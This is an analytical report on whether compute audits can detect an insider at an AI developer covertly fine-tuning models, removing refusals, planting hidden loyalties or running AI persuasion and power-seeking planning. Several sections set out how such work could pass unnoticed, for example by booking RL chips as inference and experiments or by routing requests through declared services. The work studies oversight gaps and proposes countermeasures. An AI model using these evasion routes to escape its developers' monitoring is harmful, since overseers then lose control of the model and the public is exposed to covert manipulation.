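### Fine-tuning takes almost nothing

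An insider who only wants to change an existing model needs far less compute. Engineers estimate it with a simple formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the weights that a model uses for each token. Training a model with 100 billion of them on a billion tokens of examples, roughly 750 million words, takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP. At 40% of peak, that is about 420 H100-hours, or a little over two days on a single eight-chip server. The reference developer's whole fleet supplies that many chip-hours in less than a second. Even the 0.1% remainder, at 1.2 million chip-hours a month, is enough for almost 3,000 such jobs.

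Lower legal thresholds wouldn't cover the job in this example either. Rahman describes a proposed treaty that would ban fine-tuning above 10^23 FLOP and monitor training above 10^22 FLOP. He considers it the most restrictive plan for regulating compute in the literature, yet the job is about 17 times smaller than its monitoring threshold.

Seferis and Fist acknowledge this gap in their own proposal. They cite work showing that people can cheaply strip the safety training from models whose weights are public, and they would like removing safeguards to cost about as much as training the model. One research group has proposed a method meant to help with this, but Seferis and Fist consider its value for frontier models unproven. They are concerned with outsiders who download a model, but an insider with access to the weights of an unreleased model is in much the same position.

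Fine-tuning updates weights, so a probe on the right chip might detect it. But fine-tuning is routine, so detecting it would prove little. The auditor would need to know what was in the training examples, and couldn't learn that from chip-hours or power readings.

### Reinforcement learning looks partly like inference

Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training in which a model attempts tasks, receives scores and learns from them. Developers use it heavily to improve reasoning. It combines inference and training, because the model has to generate its attempts through inference before the chips can adjust its weights.

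In reinforcement learning, generating attempts often takes up most of the time. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains that ordinary pre-training uses a fixed set of text, whereas a model in reinforcement learning changes with every update and must keep producing new attempts. According to *SortedRL* (2026), generation can consume 70% of the computing resources when answers run to 16,000 tokens.

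*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) gives measurements from two fairly small models. In the main reinforcement-learning stage, generation took 81% of the time in a typical step for one model and 87% for the other. That stage used 1,697 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip), compared with 327 for all the other training stages combined. The proportions vary by stage, and in an earlier one that used much less compute, generation took only 37% and 23% of the time.

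The developer can also run generation and weight updates on different machines. *ReFlow* (2026) describes how newer systems increasingly let one group of chips generate attempts while another updates the weights. A probe on a chip in the first group would record only inference, although every token the chip generates is part of a training run. If generation took 80% of the chip-hours in a hidden run on 17,000 H100-equivalents, only 3,400 H100-equivalents would show weight updates.

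Splitting reinforcement learning between chips that generate text and chips that update weights affects how an auditor can classify the work, but not the total compute. Hidden reinforcement learning on 160,000 chips would leave the same gap in the account as hidden pre-training. However, an insider could record the generating chips as internal inference and the updating chips as a modest experiment, so that neither entry looks suspicious. A steady flow of generated text into the cluster that updates weights would reveal this, if the auditor can inspect traffic between the two groups. The building-level method may help less here because each step in the main CantoneseLLM stage took a median of about 8 or 15 minutes, compared with a rhythm of about one second in the simulated training runs.

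### Spreading a run over several sites

A run can be spread across several buildings. Newer training methods let groups of chips work separately for longer before they combine their results, which greatly reduces the data they exchange. Seferis and Fist doubted that this would soon matter at the frontier, because the experiments they cited involved models with at most a billion parameters. Later evidence weakens that doubt. Rahman describes a model with 72 billion parameters that its developers trained over the internet, using 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, though that is still only about a thousandth of the compute used by the run in the example.

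Rahman built a simulator to estimate how large a training run such methods could support. He concludes that a well-funded developer could, at high cost, exceed the compute thresholds in current laws using groups of chips too small for any proposed registration rule to cover. He extrapolates from experiments with much smaller models and far fewer sites, and warns that the exact figures become very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP.

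If an insider at a large company spreads a training run across distant sites, however, the company's chips still appear in its inventory. When the auditor adds up all the sites, a run in ten buildings leaves at least as much compute unaccounted for as a run in one, and usually more because distributed training wastes compute. Spreading out the run does weaken the evidence from fast links and from the power draw of any one building. The account fails only if the insider uses chips that aren't on the company's books.

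Most of Rahman's countermeasures are meant to find such chips. He recommends a registry of who owns AI chips, with a way to verify their location, and inspections at short notice. He would also require registration of clusters with a lot of memory, even if they are slow, because memory limits the size of model a small site can hold. Whistleblower programmes should become more effective as an operation spreads, since each extra site needs people to install and maintain it. Hardware purchases on this scale also leave financial records. He rejects limits on internet speed as impractical and expects little from monitoring internet traffic.

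### Covert changes, from a new model to a few documents

The following table applies the 90-day example to changes of very different sizes. The further training in the fourth row uses the same model with 100 billion active parameters.

| Covert change | H100-equivalent hours | Share of the fleet over 90 days | Would it stand out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model, 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 350 million | 9.5% | Yes, with any of the three remainders |
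| New model, 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 46 million | 1.2% | Yes at 0.1%, barely at 1% |
| New model, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 15 million | 0.4% | Only at 0.1% |
| Further training on a trillion tokens | 420,000 | 0.01% | No |
| Fine-tuning on a billion tokens | 420 | 0.00001% | No |
| Secret loyalty planted in a declared run | Possibly almost none | Close to zero | No |

Compute accounting is therefore good at detecting the secret training of a new frontier model but poor at detecting changes to an existing one. Even a trillion tokens of further training, enough to change a model substantially, would use far too little compute for the most precise of the three accounts to detect. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that compute.

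## How much inference persuasion and strategic planning need

An insider with a capable model that won't refuse can misuse it through inference alone. Two obvious uses are persuading a large part of an electorate and planning a bid for power. Roughly estimating the compute for either requires little more than the number of tokens.

### Ten million conversations or a thousand planners

A model performs about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token it reads or writes. With 100 billion active parameters, a token therefore costs 2 × 10^11 FLOP. If the servers reach 10% of peak speed, one H100-equivalent performs 10^14 FLOP per second:

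tokens per second = 10^14 ÷ (2 × 10^11) = 500

This standard conversion turns any number of tokens into a number of chips. Suppose an insider's campaign holds 10 million conversations in 30 days (2.6 million seconds), and each takes 10,000 tokens:

chips needed = (10^7 × 10^4) ÷ (500 × 2.6 × 10^6) ≈ 77

Each conversation would occupy one H100-equivalent for 20 seconds.

Real conversations suggest that 10,000 tokens is about right. In the experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI persuaders wrote 294 words per reply and the median conversation had six exchanges, which comes to about 2,350 tokens of writing. The model also has to process the whole conversation so far before each new reply, and re-reading its own earlier replies adds another 5,900 tokens. The other person's messages and the campaign's instructions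 bring the total to roughly 10,000. Servers can store intermediate results from earlier exchanges and skip most of the re-reading, so the true figure could be much lower.

For strategic planning, suppose the insider runs 1,000 copies of the model continuously, each generating 50 tokens a second. Their combined output of 50,000 tokens a second takes 100 H100-equivalents. Each copy produces about 3.2 million words a day, and together the copies run for as many hours a week as 4,200 full-time employees work.

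The campaign and the planners together need 177 chips, about a tenth of the 1,700 chips that even the most precise of the three compute accounts leaves unexplained. Any of the assumptions could be badly wrong, so the next table shows the effect of changing them tenfold.

| Change | Chips for the campaign | Chips for the planners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 100 |
| Model a tenth of the size | 8 | 10 |
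| Model ten times the size | 770 | 1,000 |
| Ten times as many tokens per conversation | 770 | Not applicable |
| Ten times as much re-reading per conversation, or ten tokens read for every token a planner writes | 610 | 1,100 |

The last row is pessimistic because a chip can process many input tokens at once, so it processes input faster than it generates output. The row would fit a planner that rereads a 100,000-token dossier after every 10,000 tokens it generates.

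The number of exchanges can matter more than the table suggests. With 60 exchanges instead of six, the model would re-read more than a hundred times as much text from its own replies, and the campaign would need about 5,500 chips if the servers stored no results, or about 200 if they did. Errors in the assumptions also multiply. If the model were ten times the size and conversations had ten times as many tokens, the campaign would need 7,700 chips, which is more than the 0.1% remainder but less than half of the 1% remainder.

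### AI against human persuaders

These numbers matter only if the conversations change people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, who work mainly at Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people from Prolific, which pays people to take part in research.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Persuaders who were ordinary Prolific users could earn only a £10 bonus, while the other human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues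 and were paid to research them for about eight hours.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary Prolific users | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

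No individual human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average. Among participants who began by opposing the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

Earlier work had already shown large effects, though without the human comparison. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK, covering 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid. Models moved opinion by 8.3 points when simply told to be as persuasive as they could, and by 10.6 when told to concentrate on facts and evidence.

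Choices between candidates may be harder to shift. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had models argue for a leading candidate in the 2024 US presidential election and in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. In the US experiment, which had more than 2,000 participants, about six minutes with a pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, according to Bailey and Torres (2025) in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. The abstract of the *Nature* paper describes the effects as larger than the typical effects of video advertisements.

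### More text matters more than a bigger model

The *Science* study found that persuasion improves only modestly with model size, so an insider has less reason to use the largest model available, which would take more compute to run. The persuasive effect rose by 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, despite being the same size, because OpenAI had post-trained them differently. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

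The amount of information made a much larger difference. In the contest with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a restricted AI that, much like the debaters, wrote messages of about 55 words and took about 92 seconds over each. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted AI. Across the groups, the number of claims closely predicted the persuasive effect, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. The commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* reports that when Lin and colleagues told a model not to use factual claims, it became much less persuasive.

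So the insider does want long replies, but the estimate of 77 chips is already based on them. A campaign could also use less compute. In the *Science* study, a conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message from the same model, so the message had about two-thirds of the conversation's effect. Generating ten million separate messages of that length would take about two H100-equivalents for a month, and a single message sent to everyone would only have to be generated once.

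Writing many candidate replies and sending the best one takes more compute. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned a scoring model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, another model wrote 12 or 20 candidates, and the scoring model picked one. With 20 candidates and two models of equal size, each conversation would take about 110,000 tokens, and the campaign would need roughly 850 chips. For leading commercial models, the method added only 0.6 points on average, so an insider would have little reason to use it.

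The scoring model helped weaker models more. With it, the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a free model with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to 9, level with one version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little compute could build persuasive systems. But the scoring model was itself a version of GPT-4o, so the complete system was not small. The result still suggests that a persuasion campaign doesn't require the best model, and that people outside frontier companies could attempt one.

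### How long the change lasts, and whether people act on it

In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports in its summary that about a third of the effect on candidate preferences remained after more than a month.

Most of the persuasive effect fades over longer periods. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, and 2,782 of them rated the same policy positions. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. An insider would therefore have to run the campaign shortly before a vote or repeat it. Ten rounds in ten months would keep the same 77 chips in use throughout, but nobody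 yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or people tire of them.

Persuasion also has to get people to act on their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 people in the UK to discuss a real petition with an AI and then gave them the chance to sign it. Signatures counted only if participants entered their name and email address on a separate website. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

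However, the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The fact-heavy approach was among the best at changing opinions and the worst of eight at getting people to sign, though it still added 16.2 points. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Getting sympathisers to protest may therefore require a different campaign from winning over opponents, but the number of tokens would be similar.

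AI can also persuade people to donate small sums. In the fourth experiment comparing AI with human persuaders, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had collected for the charity for seven years raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. Signing a petition or giving away part of a pound is much easier than joining an illegal seizure of power, and these experiments don't show that AI could persuade people to join one.

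### The cost of reaching people

All these researchers paid people to talk to an AI, but a campaign has to find its own audience, which appears to cost far more than the computing.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat with a political chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.68, including about five cents for inference. In a second round, they offered a $1 payment, and the advertisement reached 8,253 people, 73 of whom wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

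Chen and colleagues then combined these costs with results from their survey experiments, in which a conversation with a chatbot raised support for a policy by about 5 percentage points, measured a month later.

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement with $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 |
| Recruitment through Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |
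| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | $100 |

The chatbot looks cheaper than the video, but the comparison depends on a very uneven assumption. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how well a video's effect in a survey would carry over to real advertising, where viewers pay less attention. The median answer was 14%. For their calculation they used the lowest answer, 1%, while assuming that the chatbot would keep 100% of its effect. With the median answer instead, the video would cost about $7 per person persuaded and beat the chatbot easily. (These are also people who came to support a policy, which is easier to achieve than a changed vote.)

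Finding enough people willing to talk is the larger difficulty. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the paid advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 people. Fewer than ten H100-equivalents could handle those conversations in a month. At the same response rate, the campaign of 10 million conversations would have to show its advertisement to 1.1 billion people. Chen and colleagues think their rate may be high, because a university ran the advertisements and universities tend to recruit more survey respondents than other sponsors do.

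An insider at a large AI company may be able to avoid this. As Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out, hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Someone who could change how the company's own product discusses a candidate would need no advertisements and almost no extra compute, because the company would be serving those conversations anyway. The manipulation would reach a huge audience, so many people could notice it. It would probably also work less well per conversation, because most users come for help with something else and won't spend 14 minutes debating policy.

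### Why a real campaign may persuade far fewer people

The researchers who found these effects also give many of the reasons to doubt that the effects would carry over to politics. Their participants had agreed to take part, were paid, and gave the AI their attention. Long, information-dense conversations persuade best, but they are also the ones people are least likely to sustain voluntarily, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues call a "critical bottleneck". In real media, audience size also varies far more than persuasiveness, so a mediocre message with a large audience can have more effect than an excellent one that few people read.

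Across two experiments with more than 10,000 participants, Chen and colleagues found that even inside the survey, a chatbot was only about as persuasive as a three-minute video of a teacher or real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The design may partly explain this, because their chatbots used older models and wrote about 260 to 280 words in a typical conversation, less than the AI in the contest with debaters wrote in a single reply. But the result shows that an interactive AI doesn't automatically outperform an ordinary advertisement.

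Suspicion could also make AI less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports this effect in conversations where ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics. Merely knowing that a machine wrote the text seems to matter less. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average, with no significant difference between those labelled as AI and those labelled as human. The AI in the *Nature* experiments also persuaded participants, who knew that it would try to, according to Nature Asia (2025).

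The doubts about real campaigns seem well founded, but they concern how much each conversation achieves. If a real conversation had only 14% of the effect measured in a survey (the experts' median for video, not a measurement of chatbots), the insider could compensate by holding seven times as many conversations. That many would take about 550 chips, still fewer than the smallest remainder contains. At Chen and colleagues' prices, the advertising would cost about $260 million. Most such campaigns would run out of money or willing listeners long before they ran out of chips.

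### Planning and the price of hard problems

No comparable experiment exists for political planning, so the best available evidence on how much compute it needs comes from other kinds of difficult reasoning. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A mathematician selected them for importance and difficulty. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

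OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. Four other leading models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, which brought the total to five. The whole effort cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original test.

To compare this with the planners, assume that an H100-equivalent costs $2 an hour and that all the money went on chip time.

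| Work | Cost | Chip-hours | Chips for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One problem, at the limit | $300 | 150 | 0.2 |
| Original test of Astra | $20,000 | 10,000 | 14 |
| 1,000 planners | $144,000 | 72,000 | 100 |
| All attempts with Astra | $220,000 | 110,000 | 150 |

Epoch AI counted the spending at the developers' standard prices, which presumably include a profit, so the work probably took less chip time than the spending suggests. Even so, the effort that solved five notable open problems was about as large as 1,000 planners working for a month. If computing helps with political strategy to a similar degree, 100 chips could support a serious attempt at it.

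More money did not reliably produce more solutions. Astra solved one of the five problems in all six attempts, for between $47 and $271 each time. It solved two others only once in three attempts, and in 172 further attempts it solved none of the remaining problems. At these budgets, the model's ability was the limit for most of the list. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, 2026, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. AI companies disclose little about how they get such results, so that jump may be due to a newer model or a much larger budget.

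Mathematics is an imperfect stand-in for strategy, and using it could lead us to overestimate or underestimate what planning costs. Writing a proof in Lean can take a lot of extra work. For an earlier Erdős problem, an 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of code, partly because Lean's library lacked a result that the paper could cite. A political plan doesn't have to be translated into Lean, so a useful one might cost much less than $300.

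A model can fail at a proof hundreds of times and still succeed, because a proof checker can identify a correct attempt. But a political plan, as Davidson noted, plays out only once, and its success may depend on facts that other people keep secret.

This limits how much computing power an insider could usefully devote to planning. A thousand copies would write over 3 billion words a day, far more than one person could read. The insider could have other copies grade the plans, and if they read every draft once, the number of chips needed would roughly double to 200. But the graders would probably share many of the planners' blind spots. A human expert might catch some of them, but the insider would have to tell that person about the plan.

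## Why such use disappears in a developer's ordinary inference

The persuasion campaign of 10 million conversations, at 10,000 tokens each, would use 100 billion tokens. The 1,000 planners would write another 130 billion over their month of work. Large AI companies process that much text in minutes.

### Customer traffic at OpenAI and Google

Businesses mostly reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send it requests. In its March 31 funding announcement, OpenAI (2026) stated that its APIs processed more than 15 billion tokens a minute. The whole campaign would equal under seven minutes of that traffic, and the campaign and the planners together about 15 minutes. The figure presumably excludes ChatGPT, which had more than 900 million weekly users at the time.

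Google's figures are higher and show how fast such traffic grows. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported in its *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) that direct use of its models through the API ran at seven billion tokens a minute. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that the rate had reached 16 billion by the spring of 2026 and about 22 billion by July. Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026) quotes Pichai putting it at nearly 32 billion on October 28. Google has also given a total for all its products of 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026.

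| Traffic | Tokens in a month | Campaign's share | Time to process the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products, May 2026 | 3.2 × 10^15 | 0.003% | 1.4 minutes |
| Google's model APIs, October 2026 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 0.007% | 3.1 minutes |
| OpenAI's APIs, March 2026 | 6.5 × 10^14 | 0.015% | 6.7 minutes |

Some individual customers also use as many tokens as the campaign did. Pichai said in July that more than 2,000 enterprises had each used over 100 billion tokens in the previous 12 months, and that nearly 500 of Google's cloud customers had each processed over a trillion. A trillion tokens a year averages 83 billion a month, so each of those cloud customers matches the campaign's token use about every five weeks.

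### What a token count measures

These companies publish token counts to show investors and customers how quickly demand is growing. The counts are a poor measure of compute because the compute needed per token can vary widely, depending on the model and on whether the token is input or output.

Prices give an idea of how much the computing per token varies. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* lists GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, and the larger GPT-5.6 Terra at $2 and $12. An output token from Terra therefore costs 60 times as much as an input token for Luna. Prices also reflect profit margins and competition, but a gap that wide must come partly from differences in computing.

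Most API tokens probably take less compute than the standard conversion suggests. At 500 tokens a second per H100-equivalent, the 15 billion tokens a minute that go through OpenAI's API would occupy 500,000 H100-equivalents. That is almost 30% of the reference developer's fleet, not counting ChatGPT or training. The real number is probably much lower, since many customers use small models and servers can skip text they have already processed.

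An insider who used a large model would take up a bigger share of the compute than of the tokens. If each token in the campaign needed ten times as much compute as the average API token, the campaign would use as much compute as 67 minutes of OpenAI's API traffic, or 0.15% of a month's. That is still a very small share, but because of this difference the percentages in the table can't be read as shares of compute.

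### Staff use of an unreleased model

None of this customer traffic runs on models the company has not released. Someone misusing the newest, unreleased model should therefore be compared with other staff, who are far fewer than the customers.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The company counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. At an assumed $2 per million tokens, the campaign would cost $200,000. A researcher at the 90th percentile uses that much inference in 29 days, and the median researcher in 11 months.

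The $2 figure is a round number, so it needs checking. About 2,350 of the 10,000 tokens in each conversation are output, so the campaign would cost about $43,500 at Luna's prices and $435,000 at Terra's. The $200,000 figure falls between the two. An unreleased model might well cost more to run than Luna or Terra.

A widely reported bill offers another check. Peter Steinberger, who joined OpenAI in February 2026, posted a screenshot of an API dashboard showing 603 billion tokens. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* (2026), the usage came from about 100 instances of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which carries out programming tasks with little supervision. A team of three ran the instances to develop OpenClaw, an open-source project, with GPT-5.5 as the main model. Headlines such as PC Gamer's *The creator of OpenClaw used $1,300,000+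 of OpenAI tokens in 30 days* attribute all of this usage to one person.

The bill therefore covers three people's use and is not evidence about an unreleased model. It works out at $2.16 per million tokens, close to the assumed price. The average request involved about 79,000 tokens, presumably because coding agents keep rereading long files and their own earlier work. In one month, the three people used six times as many tokens as the campaign, working openly and at their employer's expense.

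Other reports describe individual use at a similar scale. An OpenAI engineer processed 210 billion tokens in one week of March 2026, the most of any employee, according to The Star's *More! More! More! Tech workers max out their AI use* (2026). At Meta, the heaviest user processed about 280 billion tokens in 30 days, and all employees together processed more than 60 trillion, according to SemiAnalysis' *Tokenbudgeting our conversations*.

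OpenAI's percentiles also imply a minimum for its researchers' combined spending. Of every 100 researchers, the top ten spend at least $7,000 a day each and the next 40 at least $600 each. Together they spend at least $94,000 a day, or $2.8 million in 30 days. In a research organisation of 1,000 people (an illustrative number), the 30-day total would be at least $28 million, and a $200,000 campaign would be at most 0.7% of it.

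So the campaign's share of researchers' spending could be about 45 times its share of OpenAI's API tokens. The share would be higher if the company counted each model separately. If only a tenth of staff use went to the unreleased model, the campaign could make up as much as 7% of the staff's use of that model. Counting the text that the model generates in testing and reinforcement learning would lower the figure.

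The planners would be easier to notice than the campaign if the company measured how long agents run. OpenAI calculates that its research organisation gets 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, which comes to 3,100 agent-days per working day for 1,000 researchers. A thousand planners running around the clock would add 3,000, nearly doubling the total. But they would write only 4.3 billion tokens a day, less than 1% of the 470 billion that the 1,000 researchers' daily spending would buy at $2 per million.

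The two measures differ because the planners in the example mainly write, while coding agents reread text and so process far more of it per hour. Writing also costs more than rereading. At Terra's output price, a month of the planners would cost about $1.6 million, as much as seven researchers at the 90th percentile spend. An auditor should therefore ask for agent hours and costs as well as token counts. But the figure of 1,000 planners is arbitrary, and 50 would add only about 5% to the agent hours.

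### Too small to measure

To stand out in the unexplained remainder, misuse has to be clearly larger than the error in the account. Let s be the share of the company's capacity that the misuse takes up, and σ the standard error of the account as a fraction of the same capacity. The auditor can detect the misuse if

s > k × σ

where k determines how often honest companies set off the alarm. With k = 2 and normally distributed errors, an honest company with monthly accounts would set it off about once every four years. With k = 3, it would do so about once in 60 years. An accusation of secretly misusing AI is serious, and an auditor checks many accounts, so three standard errors seems a reasonable minimum.

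The campaign's 77 H100-equivalents are 0.0045% of the reference developer's 1.7 million. The error would have to be below

0.0045% ÷ 3 = 0.0015%

which is 26 chips, or the work that the whole fleet does in 39 seconds of a 30-day month. In the invented monthly account, where the auditor knew every declared entry to within 3%, the combined error was at best 20 million chip-hours, or 1.6% of capacity. That is about a thousand times too large. Adding the planners to the campaign hardly helps, because detecting all 177 chips would still require an error below 0.0035%.

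The campaign uses about 55,000 chip-hours, less than ordinary accidents waste. A training run on 100,000 chips would waste as much as the campaign uses if it crashed and took 33 minutes to restart.

Averaging many months of accounts would not give the auditor the necessary precision either. Averaging reduces independent random errors in proportion to the square root of the number of accounts, so a thousandfold improvement would take about a million monthly accounts, or roughly 100,000 years. It does not reduce errors that recur every month, such as a wrong assumption about utilisation. A campaign that lasts one month would also become a smaller part of the average with every month added.

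It makes more sense to draw up accounts for smaller groups of chips.

| Chips covered by the account | H100-equivalents | Campaign's share | Error must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company | 1,700,000 | 0.0045% | 0.0015% |
| Internal inference in the invented account | 139,000 | 0.055% | 0.018% |
| A separate pool for one model | 10,000 | 0.77% | 0.26% |
| A small restricted pool | 1,000 | 7.7% | 2.6% |

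An error of 2.6% seems achievable with good company records. A developer that confined its most dangerous model to a small pool of chips could, in principle, notice 77 of them doing undeclared work. This only works if the insider has to use that pool, and detection gets harder as more staff use the model and the pool grows.

Designers of compute checks have recognised limits of this kind. One of the smallest activities that Baker and colleagues want to detect, 2,000 chips running for three months, would take 4.3 million chip-hours, almost 80 times as many as the campaign. Their methods would probably miss the campaign, but Baker and colleagues did not propose them for anything so small.

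The legal scholar Nicholas Caputo raised a similar problem for regulators in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025). "Reasoning" models do better by generating more text before they answer, so progress depends more on inference, and laws based on training compute cover less of that progress. One remedy he considers is requiring cloud companies to track large amounts of inference and report any that exceed a threshold set above the compute used to train the model.

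The campaign would fall far below such a threshold. It needs 2 × 10^22 FLOP, about a three-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-5. Caputo warns that the approach might fail if dangerous uses don't need extraordinary amounts of compute. His proposal also exempts authorised spending and trusted parties, and a developer's own staff would normally qualify.

### Correctly booked as ordinary inference

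Now suppose that the auditor has solved the measurement problem and every figure in the account is exact. If the insider's requests run on a service that the company has declared, the entry for that service already includes them. With T for the total without the misuse, D for the declared work without it, and u for the compute that the misuse adds:

unexplained remainder = (T + u) − (D + u) = T − D

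In the invented account, the campaign would raise internal inference from 100 million chip-hours to 100.055 million. The total would rise by the same 0.055 million, so the remainder would stay at 12 million.

The same would be true of misuse a thousand times larger, and of misuse in the restricted pool of 1,000 chips. The campaign would be large enough to measure in that pool, but the auditor would find no undeclared work if the campaign's requests went through the pool's declared service.

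The campaign can disappear into a developer's ordinary inference without anyone falsifying a record, because "internal inference" describes it accurately. By contrast, an insider who recorded a training run as an experiment would be making a false entry, which probes or network traffic might expose. A sensor on the chip would correctly identify the campaign as inference, and re-execution (re-running a sample of the work) would confirm that the declared model had produced the recorded output. The campaign would pass both checks because they test whether the company described the computation truthfully.

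Extra requests may not increase the total chip-hours, because companies reserve chips for inference services in advance. The requests can use chip-hours that are already counted and raise only the chips' utilisation.

If there is no spare capacity, the insider's requests displace somebody else's. In July, Pichai described Google as still "supply constrained", meaning that it could not meet all the demand for its models. A company in that position keeps its chips busy whatever the mix of work, so total compute use is very weak evidence of who is using them.

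The total number of chips in use can stay nearly constant while their allocation among models changes sharply, as happened in some of OpenAI's workloads in August 2026. After preliminary evidence suggested that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI restricted where staff could run it. Over the following week, in the reinforcement-learning workloads that OpenAI analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of that fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the chips and that the total for these workloads fell by only about 2%.

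People inside the company knew about the restrictions, and the work was training, so this was not concealment. According to OpenAI, researchers quickly found other uses for the chips because chips are valuable and flexible. But an auditor who saw only the total could have missed that work on the company's most sensitive model had fallen by more than half. A campaign that needs 77 chips would have a far smaller effect.

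More precise meters and smaller accounts can help when misuse is too small to measure, but not when the company has correctly counted the misuse as inference, because then the auditor has to find out what the requests were for. Caputo makes the same point about cloud companies, writing that monitoring inference would be more intrusive than checking for large training runs because it means learning something about the purpose of the compute.

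### Alarms on individual spending

An auditor with a complete account can still check whether an entry is unusually large. Comparing a whole service's usage from month to month is unlikely to work, because services grow too fast. Between July 22 and October 28, Google's API traffic rose by about 10 billion tokens a minute. On average, each day's total exceeded the previous day's by almost 150 billion tokens, which is more than the entire campaign uses.

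The campaign would be easier to spot in individual employees' spending, which OpenAI's percentiles show a company can collect. If one employee ran the campaign evenly over 30 days, it would add about $6,700 a day to that person's usage. How much this stands out depends on the person.

| Employee | Usual spending per day | With the campaign | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median OpenAI researcher | $600 | $7,300 | 12 times as much |
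| Researcher at the 90th percentile | $7,000 | $13,700 | Twice as much |
| OpenAI's heaviest user in March 2026, at $2 per million tokens | $60,000 | $66,700 | 11% more |

An alarm set at a fixed daily amount would either go off constantly or miss the campaign. A limit of $7,000 a day would flag a tenth of OpenAI's researchers for ordinary use, causing 100 alarms a day in an organisation of 1,000. A limit of $60,000 would prevent almost all of these alarms, but the first two employees in the table could run the campaign without coming close to it.

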